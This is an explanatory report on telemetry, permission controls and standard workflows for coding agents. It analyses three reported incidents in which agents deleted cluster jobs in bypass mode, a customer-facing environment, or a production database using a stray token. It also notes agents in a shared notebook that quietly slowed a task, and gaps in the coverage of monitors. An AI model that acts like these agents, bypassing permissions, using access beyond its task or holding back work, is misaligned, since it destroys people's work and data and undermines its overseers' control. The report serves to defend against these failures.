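# Telemetry and standard workflows as preconditions for scaling autonomous coding agents in engineering organisations

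## What changes when engineers build their own agent workflows?

A coding agent is a language model that completes a task over many steps, using tools to read files, run commands and change code. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Coding agents grew out of autocomplete tools, which suggested the next line while a programmer typed. OpenAI's *Building an AI-native engineering team*, a 2025 guide for engineering leaders, describes how programmers next talked to models in a chat window inside the editor, and then began handing over whole pieces of work, increasingly to several agents running on remote machines.

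A model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools and context and enforces permissions. An agent workflow is a harness together with the instructions, tools, permissions, helper agents and checks set up for a kind of task. Engineers now build their own workflows, and the organisation that ships the code has to decide how far to rely on them.

Telemetry and standard workflows are two kinds of control that an organisation can put in place before it gives agents more autonomy. Telemetry is the set of records about agents' work, such as tool calls, approvals, errors and costs, that a harness and its surrounding systems produce automatically. A standard workflow is an agent workflow that the organisation maintains, versions and distributes for many engineers to use. Whether the organisation needs both before it increases autonomy depends a good deal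 on what people can see while an agent works.

### One run, from instruction to deployment

A run is one agent's work on one task, from the first instruction to the last action. When an engineer asks Claude Code to fix failing tests, the model receives much more than that request. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the harness also loads the project's instruction file (a text file of conventions and constraints, often kept in the repository), notes the agent saved in earlier sessions, short descriptions of available skills, and some reminders of its own.

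The model then works in a loop. It requests a tool call, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model picks the next call. For the failing tests, Anthropic gives a typical sequence: run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Larger tasks take dozens of such actions in a row.

The harness checks permissions before an agent acts, but the engineer does not always see what is about to happen. In Manual mode, the harness waits for the engineer's approval before it edits files or runs shell commands. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews most actions in the engineer's place. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists what the classifier should stop, including actions that go beyond the request and commands that download and execute code. The classifier is a blocking control, meaning it can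 stop an action before it takes effect. Auto mode is now the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. The engineer can still watch the screen and interrupt, but the run no longer depends on anyone doing so. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review on sensitive operations.

During long runs, an agent may also lose detailed instructions from early in the session. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and as that space fills, the harness compresses the conversation into a summary that may omit them. An engineer who began with a warning to leave the billing tables alone cannot assume that the agent still has that warning three hours later, which is why Anthropic tells users to put lasting rules in the instruction file.

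The agent hands the work back when the tests pass. But the agent may have written those tests, and a passing test is good evidence only if the test is good. OpenAI's guide tells engineers to read model-written tests for shortcuts and empty stubs, and to confirm that a new test fails before the feature exists.

The change then goes into a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the shared codebase. Traditionally, a colleague reviews it before the merge. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now checks it too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, in a retrospective analysis, this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. At OpenAI, agents do the first review, and engineers do the final review and the merge.

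The reviewer reads a diff, the list of changed lines. A diff does not show which commands the agent ran, which files it read, which outside services it called or which approaches it tried and dropped. Claude Code does keep a trace, an ordered record of each message, tool use and result, in a plain text file that someone could use to reconstruct the steps. By default, that file is stored in the engineer's own home directory, where a reviewer on another computer will not find it.

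Agents also work on deployment, the stage after the merge when a change reaches users. Salesforce, the business software company, wrote in May 2026 that agentic tools were managing deployments as well as writing code and reviewing pull requests. The harness takes a snapshot of each file before an edit so that the engineer can undo it, but Anthropic points out that these snapshots don't cover actions on remote systems such as databases, APIs and deployments. Those actions are the hardest to reverse, and a diff doesn't show them.

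### What an engineer can alter

Nearly every stage of that run has a part that the engineer can replace or adjust.

| Part | What it is | What it changes in a run |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | A text file that the agent reads at the start of its work | The conventions and constraints the model works from |
| Skill | A packaged set of instructions and scripts for one kind of task | The method; the full text loads only when the agent uses the skill |
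| External tool server | A program that connects the agent to another service, commonly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Which outside systems the agent can read or act on |
| Hook | A script that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as just before a tool call | Whether a call goes ahead, and with what input |
| Permission mode | The setting that decides which actions an agent may take without asking a person | Whether a person, a classifier or nobody reviews an action |
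| Subagent | An agent started by another agent to do part of its task | How much of the work the main conversation contains |
| Scheduled or unattended run | A run that a timer or another program starts | Whether anyone is present to answer a question |

Only some of these parts are enforced. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, the harness enforces permission rules, while instruction files and prompts only shape what the model tries to do. Two engineers might both want to keep agents from pushing code to the main branch. One writes that in the instruction file. The other sets a deny rule, so the harness will refuse the call, even in bypass mode, which skips almost all permission prompts. Both engineers would probably tell a manager that their agent "isn't allowed" to push to main, but this is true only for the one who set the deny rule.

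A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. It is separate from the permission mode, which determines whether the harness requests approval before an action, so an engineer can use either without the other.

Suppose the two engineers send the same request to the same model in the same repository. The first works in Manual mode with no outside connections. The second works in auto mode, has connected a server that can reach a production database, and splits the task among three subagents. The second engineer's run can do things the first one's cannot, and a person checks fewer of its steps. The model's name will not explain why one run produces a better result than the other.

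Engineers' workflows can diverge without anyone intending it. An engineer on an Enterprise plan with a version of Claude Code older than 2.1.283 starts in Manual mode unless a setting changes this, while a colleague who has updated starts in auto mode. Engineers can select auto mode in their personal settings file but not in the project's settings file. An administrator can switch auto mode off for the whole organisation, but the organisation must first decide whether to allow it.

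Subagents make the work harder for an engineer to follow. Each subagent works in its own context and returns only a summary, so its tool calls don't appear in the main conversation. An engineer who reads that whole conversation would still have to look elsewhere to see what the subagents did beyond their own summaries.

When agents run unattended, people decide in advance which kinds of action are safe instead of judging each action as it comes up. Anthropic's *Agent loop* documents a software kit that lets engineers put the same loop inside their own programs, with their own tools, permissions and cost limits. In current versions, such a run starts in Manual mode unless the engineer chooses another mode. Nobody is there to approve anything, so the harness denies every call that needs approval unless the engineer has supplied a rule, a hook or some code to approve it.

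Checking also moves from people to the workflow. In an ordinary session, the agent edits, tests and returns something for the person to inspect. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends building verification into skills so that the work needs fewer turns. This saves time, and a well-written skill may check more consistently than a tired engineer. But checks that a person used to do now depend on a file that one engineer wrote and colleagues may never have read.

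Vendors have encouraged engineers to build their own workflows. Anthropic's *How to scale agentic coding across your engineering organization*, from October 2025, advised companies to start with 20 to 50 developers who would create their own commands, instruction files and wrapper scripts for logging in to third-party tools. By May 2026 Salesforce was describing its engineers as builders of their own agentic workflows. It also reported that the quality of instruction files varied widely across teams and that this made a large difference to the output. Salesforce gave no figures for either claim, but it was otherwise advertising its success and had little reason to invent the problem.

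One Salesforce team built its own agent workflow to move 33 API endpoints (the addresses through which programs call a service) to a new architecture. The team wrote rule files and reference implementations, then let agents build, fix and validate in loops without manual intervention. It ran several migrations in parallel in isolated environments and used reviewers' comments to update the rules. The job took 13 days against an estimate of 231 person-days, which Salesforce calls 18 times faster. That ratio divides person-days by calendar days, so it overstates the labour saved if more than one person worked on the migration. Reviewers received the work as five pull requests, the largest covering 21 endpoints.

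### How far this has gone

Salesforce began in March 2026 with a 30-day pilot of just over 200 engineers in about 44 teams. A later Salesforce post describes extending it to 15,000 engineers. The company measures adoption on a nine-stage scale, from basic code generation to fully trusted autonomous operation, and wants its whole engineering staff at stage six or beyond. In July its developers merged 88.1% more pull requests per person than a year earlier. These figures come from Salesforce itself, which also sells AI agents.

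Anthropic reported that its model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its prospectus for a stock market listing put the figure at over 90% of contributions in September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus does not define a contribution and that no third party has verified several of the company's operating metrics. Anthropic also wrote that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. For the third quarter, Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* cites a prospectus figure of more than 45 times the 2024 average. These two figures may not form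 a single trend, because the first describes a typical engineer's merged code and the second an average of contributed code.

*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, Reuters) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company had 5,300 employees at the end of September. That is too many agents for people to watch, so Anthropic relies on monitors, which are models or sets of rules that read traces and flag runs that break a user's instructions or the organisation's policy. One monitor screens every action before it happens, and another, the offline monitor, reads traces afterwards. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the offline monitor passes about 50 cases a week to humans.

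*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the hours of interactive agents outnumbered employees' hours six to one. This ratio measures running time, not the value of the work. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the study assumes a 40-hour week for people and adds up the running time of all agents and subagents, leaving out waits of more than half an hour. The study also found that even non-technical staff would need about half the working week to read everything their agents produced, and that about 80% of the time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person's next instruction. This gives organisations an incentive to remove the points where agents stop and wait, but those are often the points where a person checks the agents' work.

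Anthropic builds the tool it is measuring, so it is a poor guide to the average firm. Use of coding agents seems to be rising elsewhere too, though from a much lower base. Anthropic's economic researchers report that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

### Three claims about control

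The case for telemetry and standard workflows usually arrives as a single argument. It contains three claims, and each needs evidence of its own.

**Records of agent runs matter most for problems that don't show up in the code.** Employers have never logged every keystroke of their human programmers. They judge the code by tests, review and what happens in production, and these methods also work well for faults in an agent's code. They work badly when an agent reads a password file or alters a database on the way to a good patch, and they don't show a manager which of two home-made workflows produced better results, or why. How much an organisation needs records to know whether to trust its results therefore depends on how often trouble happens outside the diff.

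Evidence for the claim that the controls reduce harm would have to come from harm that monitors caught, or from production data such as the change failure rate (the share of deployed changes that cause a failure needing repair or reversal). Complete records are not enough, because they change nothing if nobody reads them or can act in time. Coverage, the share of agent activity that a monitor reads, limits what it can catch. Selection is also a problem, since careful organisations are more likely to adopt controls and might have had fewer failures anyway.

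The strongest claim is that the controls must come before agents get more autonomy. This could be false even if the controls work, because they might work just as well when an organisation adds them six months later. Salesforce advises other companies to build the foundation, including "observable workflows" and a starting library of skills, before they scale. But its own engineers built the layer that tracks fleets of agents, and catches problems in them, as they scaled up agentic work and found that no vendor sold what they needed. This may mean that the company was lucky to close a gap in time, or that engineers learn what they need to monitor only once the agents are running.

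## What goes wrong when an agent runs outside the organisation's view?

Public accounts of three incidents between December 2025 and July 2026 are detailed enough to compare what an agent did with what its organisation knew. The incidents happened at Anthropic, at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. In each case, the agent had wider powers than the people responsible for it realised. The organisations differed greatly in how much they could find out afterwards, and Anthropic seems to have found out the least, despite its monitoring.

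### The deleted jobs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers events up to 15 July, lists failures in the company's own safety processes. One entry is titled "An instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, describes the incident.

An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI, and its offline monitor did not cover it. Legacy instructions caused the main agent to start subagents with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag, which puts Claude Code in bypass mode. The subagents also ran outside monitoring, and one of them deleted many jobs, the programs that people had queued or running on the cluster.

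Nobody seems to have decided that unmonitored agents should work on that cluster without permission checks. The employee set the task, the instructions came from an earlier arrangement that nobody had revisited, and the employee's usage happened not to be logged. Written instructions can't switch off a permission check by themselves, but a model that can start other agents may also be able to choose the flags it starts them with. Old instructions therefore determined a setting that most organisations would want an administrator to control.

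The deletion of the jobs led Anthropic to detect the agent and shut it down, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Anthropic believes that the subagent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but can't confirm this. The cluster would look the same afterwards whether the subagent wrote too broad a filter and deleted other people's jobs by accident, could see whose jobs they were and removed them anyway to free capacity for its task, or even sabotaged them deliberately. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing whether the subagent listed the jobs before deleting them, whether that list showed their owners, which command it then ran, and what reasoning the model wrote between those steps.

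A trace contains those steps, but Anthropic had no monitoring record of this run. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary aimed at engineers, likewise attributes the uncertainty to missing execution logs. Claude Code normally also keeps a local trace, but neither commentary explains why none was available here.

The answer matters because each explanation requires a different fix. If the filter matched too much, Anthropic should stop agents from deleting jobs they did not start. If the model knowingly disregarded colleagues' work, the fault is in the model and could appear in any other workflow that uses it. As thezvi points out, the report's chapter on misalignment excludes honest mistakes, so Anthropic can't be sure whether this incident belongs there.

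Even a full trace might not have settled the question of intent. Anthropic disclosed in the same report that some training runs had accidentally exposed models' written reasoning to the reward calculation. It estimated that this affected 5.1% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% or less for the other recent models it listed. A model rewarded partly for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good. The commands in the trace would still have been solid evidence, but the reasoning beside them would have had to be read with more caution.

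According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has since added blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the permission bypass. When the report came out, offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters, and it checked only a sample of much of the traffic it did cover. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal frontier agent use and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. To explain a security drive that began in April, the company wrote that its internal use of autonomous agents had grown to a scale that traditional access and monitoring methods weren't built for.

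All of this comes from Anthropic's own account. In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). This outside review was based solely on the company's internal version of the report, so it is not an independent check on what happened on the cluster.

### The Kiro disruption at AWS

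Amazon reportedly urges its own engineers to use Kiro, the coding agent it makes. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reports that AWS engineers let Kiro change a customer-facing system in mid-December 2025, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption reportedly lasted 13 hours.

TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds that the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, and that AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it. AWS therefore had a record of the event, but outsiders have had to piece it together from the accounts of anonymous employees and a company defending its own product.

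In the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, employees said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved did not need a second person's approval before making changes, although they normally would have. One source called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention.

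Amazon replied publicly the next day, blaming a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on) and rejecting the claim that AI was the cause. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to see what they spend on AWS, in one of its 39 geographic regions. Amazon also said that compute, storage and databases kept running and that it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. The Financial Times noted that neither of the disruptions it described came close in scale to the 15-hour AWS outage of October 2025 that took ChatGPT offline.

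Amazon also disputes that there was a second event. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's claim of at least two outages, involving Kiro and another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its public reply, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the second incident happened elsewhere in Amazon's business, but Amazon did not say so in its reply.

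The two accounts of the December event conflict less than their tone suggests. Both centre on an engineer with excessive permissions, and in its reply Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment. The main disagreement is over whether it matters that an agent was doing the work. The Decoder reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon is right about the permissions, since a person with that role could presumably have deleted the environment too. But most engineers would probably look for a smaller repair before removing a live system.

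Amazon also said it had not seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To find such evidence, a company has to compare how often agents' changes and people's changes go wrong. If an agent acts under its operator's identity, an access log may show only the operator's name, which would make the comparison impossible. Amazon may have measured this carefully and found no difference, or it may have had no way to detect one.

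The explanation about permissions is also incomplete. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro by default "requests authorisation before taking any action", but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". This made it, in the phrase that Gizmodo quotes, "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Broad permissions explain how far an action could reach, but not why nobody stopped it, because a request for authorisation should appear whatever permissions the role has. Perhaps the engineer approved the deletion, or had set Kiro to proceed without asking. A log of approvals would show which of these happened. Even when approval prompts do appear, they are a weak safeguard, as Anthropic found in its own telemetry that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of them.

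After the incident, Amazon introduced safeguards that included mandatory peer review for production access. This would probably have changed the outcome if the reviewer had seen the step Kiro was about to take. But the rule might only require a colleague to approve an engineer's access for the afternoon, after which the agent could take any action that access allowed. Only a review of the action itself, or a role with narrower permissions, would reliably have preserved the environment.

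### The lost database at PocketOS

On 25 April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote on X that a coding agent had deleted his company's production database. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Crane wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that engineers use for testing.

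The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. This required a token, a string of characters that authorises calls to Railway's API. By Crane's account, the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* explains that the token also authorised deleting production storage, which the company had not realised. The volume held the production data and the recent backups. One API call deleted both, and the whole sequence took about nine seconds.

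TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* criticises PocketOS for using the agent on live infrastructure instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment. This criticism is compatible with Crane's description of a staging task, because nothing kept the agent in staging once it had a token that worked on production.

The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, and business effectively stopped for some of PocketOS's clients. Crane and Railway both say the data has been recovered. Crane called the episode evidence of "systemic failures" and named Cursor's agent and Railway's API in his timeline. He had an obvious interest in spreading the blame to his suppliers, since his own company had left the token where the agent could read it. But the sequence of events is the same however the blame is divided, and his account of the token also reflects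 badly on PocketOS.

Crane later asked the agent to explain itself, and wrote in the title of his post that it had "confessed in writing". The Verge advises readers to treat the details with caution because the chatbot reported some of them itself. When a user asks a language model why it did something, the model generates new text from the conversation. If the earlier commands are still in that conversation, the model can often list them correctly. Its explanation of its motive is also newly generated text, produced after the user has made clear that something went wrong. The agent's calls and file reads are therefore better evidence about the run than its confession.

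Even with that caution, Crane could retrace the agent's steps from the mismatch to the token to the deletion. A small software company could say more about its agent's steps than Anthropic could about its own, yet it still lost its database for more than a day. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* treats observability, the ability to see what a system is doing, as a secondary issue in the case, which seems right. A token limited to domains would have blocked the deletion call. Railway could have required confirmation before deleting a volume, but that would have helped only if a person had to confirm, because an agent can fill in a confirmation field itself. Separate backups would not have prevented the deletion, but they might have made the outage much shorter.

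### Preventing a failure and explaining it

| | Anthropic | AWS | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Open-ended work on a sensitive cluster | Resolving an issue in a system that customers use | Routine work in staging |
| What made the deletion possible | Subagents in bypass mode | A role with excessive permissions and no second approval | A domain token that also worked on production storage |
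| Record of the run | None in the company's monitoring | An internal report, never made public | Enough for the founder to retrace the steps |
| How the damage came to light | Jobs disappeared | A service went down | The company's product stopped working |
| Control that could have stopped it | A block on bypass mode, or a rule limiting the agent to its own jobs | A narrower role, or a second person's approval of the action | A token limited to domains, or a confirmation from a person |
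| What a full trace would add | Evidence on whether the deletion was a mistake | For outsiders, whether anyone approved the deletion | Probably little |

All three incidents involved a failure of permission, in which an agent could take an action that its organisation would have refused if asked. In a failure of knowledge, which is a separate problem, the organisation can't establish what the agent did or why. Anthropic had both. PocketOS had a permission failure but could describe the run fairly well. AWS's permission failure is public, but only the company knows how good its internal record is.

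Only a blocking control could have stopped any of these three deletions. Even if Anthropic had logged every command the subagent ran, the subagent would still have deleted the jobs, and the offline monitor would have processed the log only afterwards. At PocketOS, even an immediate alert would have been useless unless software acted on it, because nine seconds is too short for a person to read a warning and intervene.

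Knowledge still matters for prevention, because people at all three organisations were wrong about what an agent could do before the incidents happened. Anthropic's staff had not revisited the old instructions, the AWS engineer's permissions were broader than expected, and PocketOS did not know what its token allowed. Records of earlier runs can expose some of these errors. It seems likely, though nobody has said so publicly, that Anthropic's legacy instructions had already produced subagents in bypass mode. If so, a log of launch commands would have shown the flag, and someone could have removed the instructions before any jobs were lost. Such a log would have helped PocketOS less. If past runs used a token only to change domains, the log would not show what else the token allowed, and finding that out means checking the token itself.

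Anthropic's report also describes a safeguard failure that the company could still investigate afterwards. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should block dangerous biology requests did not run on traffic from vendors who supply human feedback, roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of their flags, so the requests they would have flagged never reached review. But Anthropic had retained transcripts of the conversations. It ran a later model over them, reviewed the 62 it flagged that did not come from authorised testing, and found no evidence of concerning misuse. The transcripts let the company investigate what had happened, which it could not do for the deleted jobs.

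Someone has to read the records agents leave. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a notebook while searching for training data that looks harmless but makes a model misbehave. One agent had misgivings about the task and wrote in the notebook that it would stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones. Other agents then did the same. The automated scores that researchers were watching stayed normal, and it took three days before someone wondered why progress was slow and found the explanation in the notebook.

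Focusing on permissions rather than records would have served PocketOS better, but permissions are a cruder tool when an agent needs a dangerous power to do its work. An agent that manages jobs on a cluster has to be able to delete some of them, and a rule that limits it to its own jobs works only if the cluster can tell them from jobs that staff started. Whatever limits the organisation sets, the agent can still misuse a permitted action, and a record may then be the only way to find out.

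The three incidents are also an unrepresentative sample, because each had obvious effects: jobs vanished, a service went down, and a database disappeared. If the subagent on Anthropic's cluster had copied a sensitive file instead of deleting jobs, nothing would have stopped working and no colleague would have had a reason to ask about it.

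## What has to be logged to reconstruct what an agent did?

An organisation has to start recording what its agents do before it knows which runs will matter. The main coding-agent vendors now supply most of the software for this, but they leave much of it off by default.

### Traces and spans

Engineers usually store the trace of a run as a tree of spans. Each span records one operation, such as a model call or a shell command, with its name, start and end times, attributes, and the identifier of the span above it. An investigator can follow those identifiers up the tree to see which subagent ran a command and which prompt started the work.

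Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot can all export telemetry through OpenTelemetry, an open standard that software teams already use for ordinary applications. The standard covers three kinds of data. Metrics are running totals, such as tokens used per hour. Events are single dated entries, such as one approval. Traces link operations into a tree.

Records from different agents are comparable only if vendors use the same names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* therefore define a span for each model call, named for the operation and the model, such as "chat gpt-4o". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extend the rules to agents. Honeycomb, an observability company, gives its customers a table of names in which a tool call is `execute_tool` plus the tool's name, and an agent's work is `invoke_agent` plus the agent's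 name.

Microsoft's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry* gives an example trace for Copilot, in which an agent span of about 15 seconds contains a 3-second model call, a 50-millisecond file read, a 2-second shell command and another 4-second model call. According to LangChain, Copilot passes the trace's identifier to the subagents it starts, so their work can join the same trace.

The conventions are still changing. They had the status "Development" in April 2026, and Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to them in five consecutive releases. One release replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Claude Code's documentation still lists the old name, so an organisation that searches all its traces by the new name will probably miss Claude Code's model calls.

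### What Claude Code, Codex and Copilot export

Claude Code sends an organisation no telemetry until someone turns it on, and traces, a beta feature, must be turned on separately. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the events then record who started the session, the model, the cost, the name of each tool, whether each call succeeded and how it got permission. By default they omit the text of prompts and replies. They also omit the arguments of tool calls, so a command that deletes a database and one that lists a folder both appear as a successful call to the shell tool.

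Further settings add commands, file paths, prompts, replies and tool output. The fullest setting exports whole requests and responses but omits the model's extended thinking. Anthropic could therefore have used this telemetry to see which commands its subagent ran on the cluster, but not the reasoning between them.

Codex also exports nothing by default and redacts prompts unless the user changes a setting (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry*, personal blog). Once export is on, each event includes the session's identifier, the model, the version of Codex and how the session started (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Observability with OpenTelemetry*). Separate event types cover prompts, model requests, decisions about tool calls, and the results of those calls.

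Copilot's data leaves out prompts, responses and tool arguments by default, GitHub writes, and each developer's client needs configuring before it sends anything.

Who can switch the telemetry off differs between the three products:

- **Claude Code:** Administrators can fix the collector, the server that receives the data, through managed settings. Claude Code then removes any conflicting address that a developer has set. But a developer can still disable metrics, events or traces unless the administrator has also locked the settings that select them.
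- **Codex:** The switch is in a configuration file, either in the project or in the developer's home directory. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* also documents a command-line flag that overrides configuration values. A company that relies on the file alone therefore leaves the decision to the developer.
- **Copilot:** Since July 2026, administrators have been able to fix the collector, decide whether to capture content, and decide whether developers may change that, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed OpenTelemetry export for VS Code and CLI* (2026). The managed value always wins.

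### A minimum record

Ten logged fields are enough to trace most faults that users notice back to the instruction that led to them. Claude Code's telemetry fully or partly supplies eight of them.

| Field | Question it answers | What Claude Code exports |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Who started the run? | An email address after a normal sign-in; with a plain API key, only an installation identifier |
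| Agent and parent agent | Which agent acted, and which agent started it? | Both identifiers, in traces |
| Model and harness version | Which software was running? | Both |
| Version of the instructions | What had the organisation told the agent to do? | No dedicated field |
| Permission mode | Which actions could go ahead without a person? | Changes of mode |
| Tool call | What did the agent do? | The tool's name; commands and file paths only if the organisation turns on tool details |
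| Approval | Who or what let the action through? | The decision, and whether it came from a person, a hook or configuration |
| Result | Did the action work? | Success or failure; the output only through traces, with another setting on |
| Commit | Which saved change to the code came out of the run? | The identifier of a commit that the agent makes, with tool details on |
| Deployment | When did the change reach users, and in which release? | Nothing; the release system has to supply this |

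Every entry also needs a time and an identifier for the run, or an investigator can't tell which entries belong together.

An organisation can fill the gap in instruction logging itself. Claude Code lets administrators attach custom attributes to every event, so a launch script could compute a fingerprint of the instruction file and attach it. The fingerprint would cover only the files the script knows about and would be out of date if someone edited them during the session.

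Claude Code logs an event when the permission mode changes, including a change into bypass mode, but a session that starts in bypass mode and stays there produces no such event. An organisation looking for subagents like the one on Anthropic's cluster should therefore also record the launch command.

Approvals can also be ambiguous. The source "config" can mean an allow rule, a company policy, the active permission mode or one of several other cases, and the event does not record which one applied. It does show that nobody answered a prompt for that call.

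### Tracing a faulty deployment

Suppose customers of an online shop report that the shop has charged them twice. The release log shows that release 812 went live at 14:05, shortly before the first complaint. One commit in that release made the payment code repeat a request after a timeout. The repeated request takes the money again if the payment provider had already taken it before the timeout.

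The team searches its telemetry for the commit and finds the run. The engineer had asked only to upgrade a networking library. The main agent gave the payment code to a subagent, which added the retries without being asked.

The run's record shows that the agent used version 14 of the instruction file. Six days earlier, a colleague had added a line to that version telling agents to retry every failed network request three times. Retrying is safe when fetching a product photo, but it can charge a card twice. The harness ran in auto mode, so nobody saw the agent's edit before it was made. The tests passed because their simulated payment provider never timed out after taking a payment.

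| Field | Value in this case | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Release 812, 14:05 | The team has to guess which of the day's merged changes was live when the complaints began |
| Commit | The change to the payment code | The team has a bad release and thousands of runs, with no firm link between them |
| Version of the instructions | Version 14 | The trail ends at the agent's edit, and the bad line stays in the file |
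| Agent and parent agent | A subagent of the main agent | The team can't tell which agent added the retries, or who gave it the work |
| Tool call | An edit to one file | The diff still shows the final code, but not the steps before it |
| Result | Tests passed | The agent may have skipped the tests, or the tests may have missed the fault |
| Permission mode | Auto | The team can't tell whether the harness should have asked a person first |
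| Approval | No person asked | A person may have read the edit and accepted it |
| Model and harness version | The versions in use that day | The team can't repeat the run under the same conditions |
| Person | The engineer who wanted the upgrade | Nobody can say what the task was supposed to include |

In this case, the team needs the deployment, the commit and the instruction version to trace the complaint to its cause. Without the other fields, it can still find the bad line but may choose the wrong repair, such as retraining reviewers who never saw the edit. Tool calls would have mattered most for the jobs deleted on Anthropic's cluster, because that deletion involved no commit or deployment.

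The link between an agent's telemetry and a released commit breaks easily. Many teams squash a pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into a new one with a new identifier. The released commit then doesn't match the one in the telemetry, and the team needs the pull request's history to connect them. Committing the agent's work by hand also breaks the link, because Claude Code reports only commits made through its shell tool.

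The record also can't prove that the new line caused the retries, only that the agent received the line. To test the cause, the team could repeat the task several times with versions 13 and 14 of the file and compare the results. If the retries appear only with version 14, the team can search for every other run that used that version and check the changes those runs made before more customers complain.

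### Where to collect the record

The harness on the developer's machine has the most detail, including the permission mode, the approvals and the subagents. But a company has to configure every machine and every kind of agent to collect it. GitLab, which sells a platform for storing and releasing code, does this in a beta product by adding hooks to Claude Code and running a background job for Cursor and Codex. The job sends sessions every 30 minutes, so the record could be lost if a temporary machine is deleted after 20 minutes.

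A model gateway is a server that routes a company's requests to models. It can record requests from any harness, including one an engineer has just written. Each request normally contains the conversation so far, so the gateway can also capture the instructions and the results of earlier tool calls. It doesn't directly record approvals or what a command did to another system. It also misses any agent that connects directly to the model provider, perhaps with an engineer's personal key, unless the company's network blocks such connections.

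The build pipeline, the automated system that tests and releases code, records which commits went into each release. If it is the only route to production, an agent can't ship code without leaving an entry there. But it doesn't record anything an agent does outside the code, such as deleting a database.

To investigate the double charges, the shop needed the harness's records of the run and the pipeline's records of the release. Trace identifiers can link the two. When tracing is on, Claude Code passes the current tool call's identifier to the commands it runs, so a deployment script that reads the identifier can add its own spans to the same trace. An agent that runs unattended inside a pipeline can also take its identifier from the pipeline. Interactive sessions ignore identifiers in their environment because they might pick up an unrelated one.

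### Gaps in the vendors' logs

The session logs that coding agents already keep may not be reliable enough to replace extra data collection. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026), a preprint from two Intel employees, describes them as vendor-specific, incomplete, and liable to change format without notice, but does not count missing events or format changes. Anthropic confirms part of this for Claude Code, whose transcript format is internal and changes between versions. Anthropic warns that software matching telemetry to transcripts can break on any release.

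Khan and K S's measurements come from 45 Copilot sessions on Khan's own workstation, with 20,577 tool calls between April and October 2026. Other companies should not expect the same error rates, because the sessions cover one developer using one product, but the same errors could occur anywhere.

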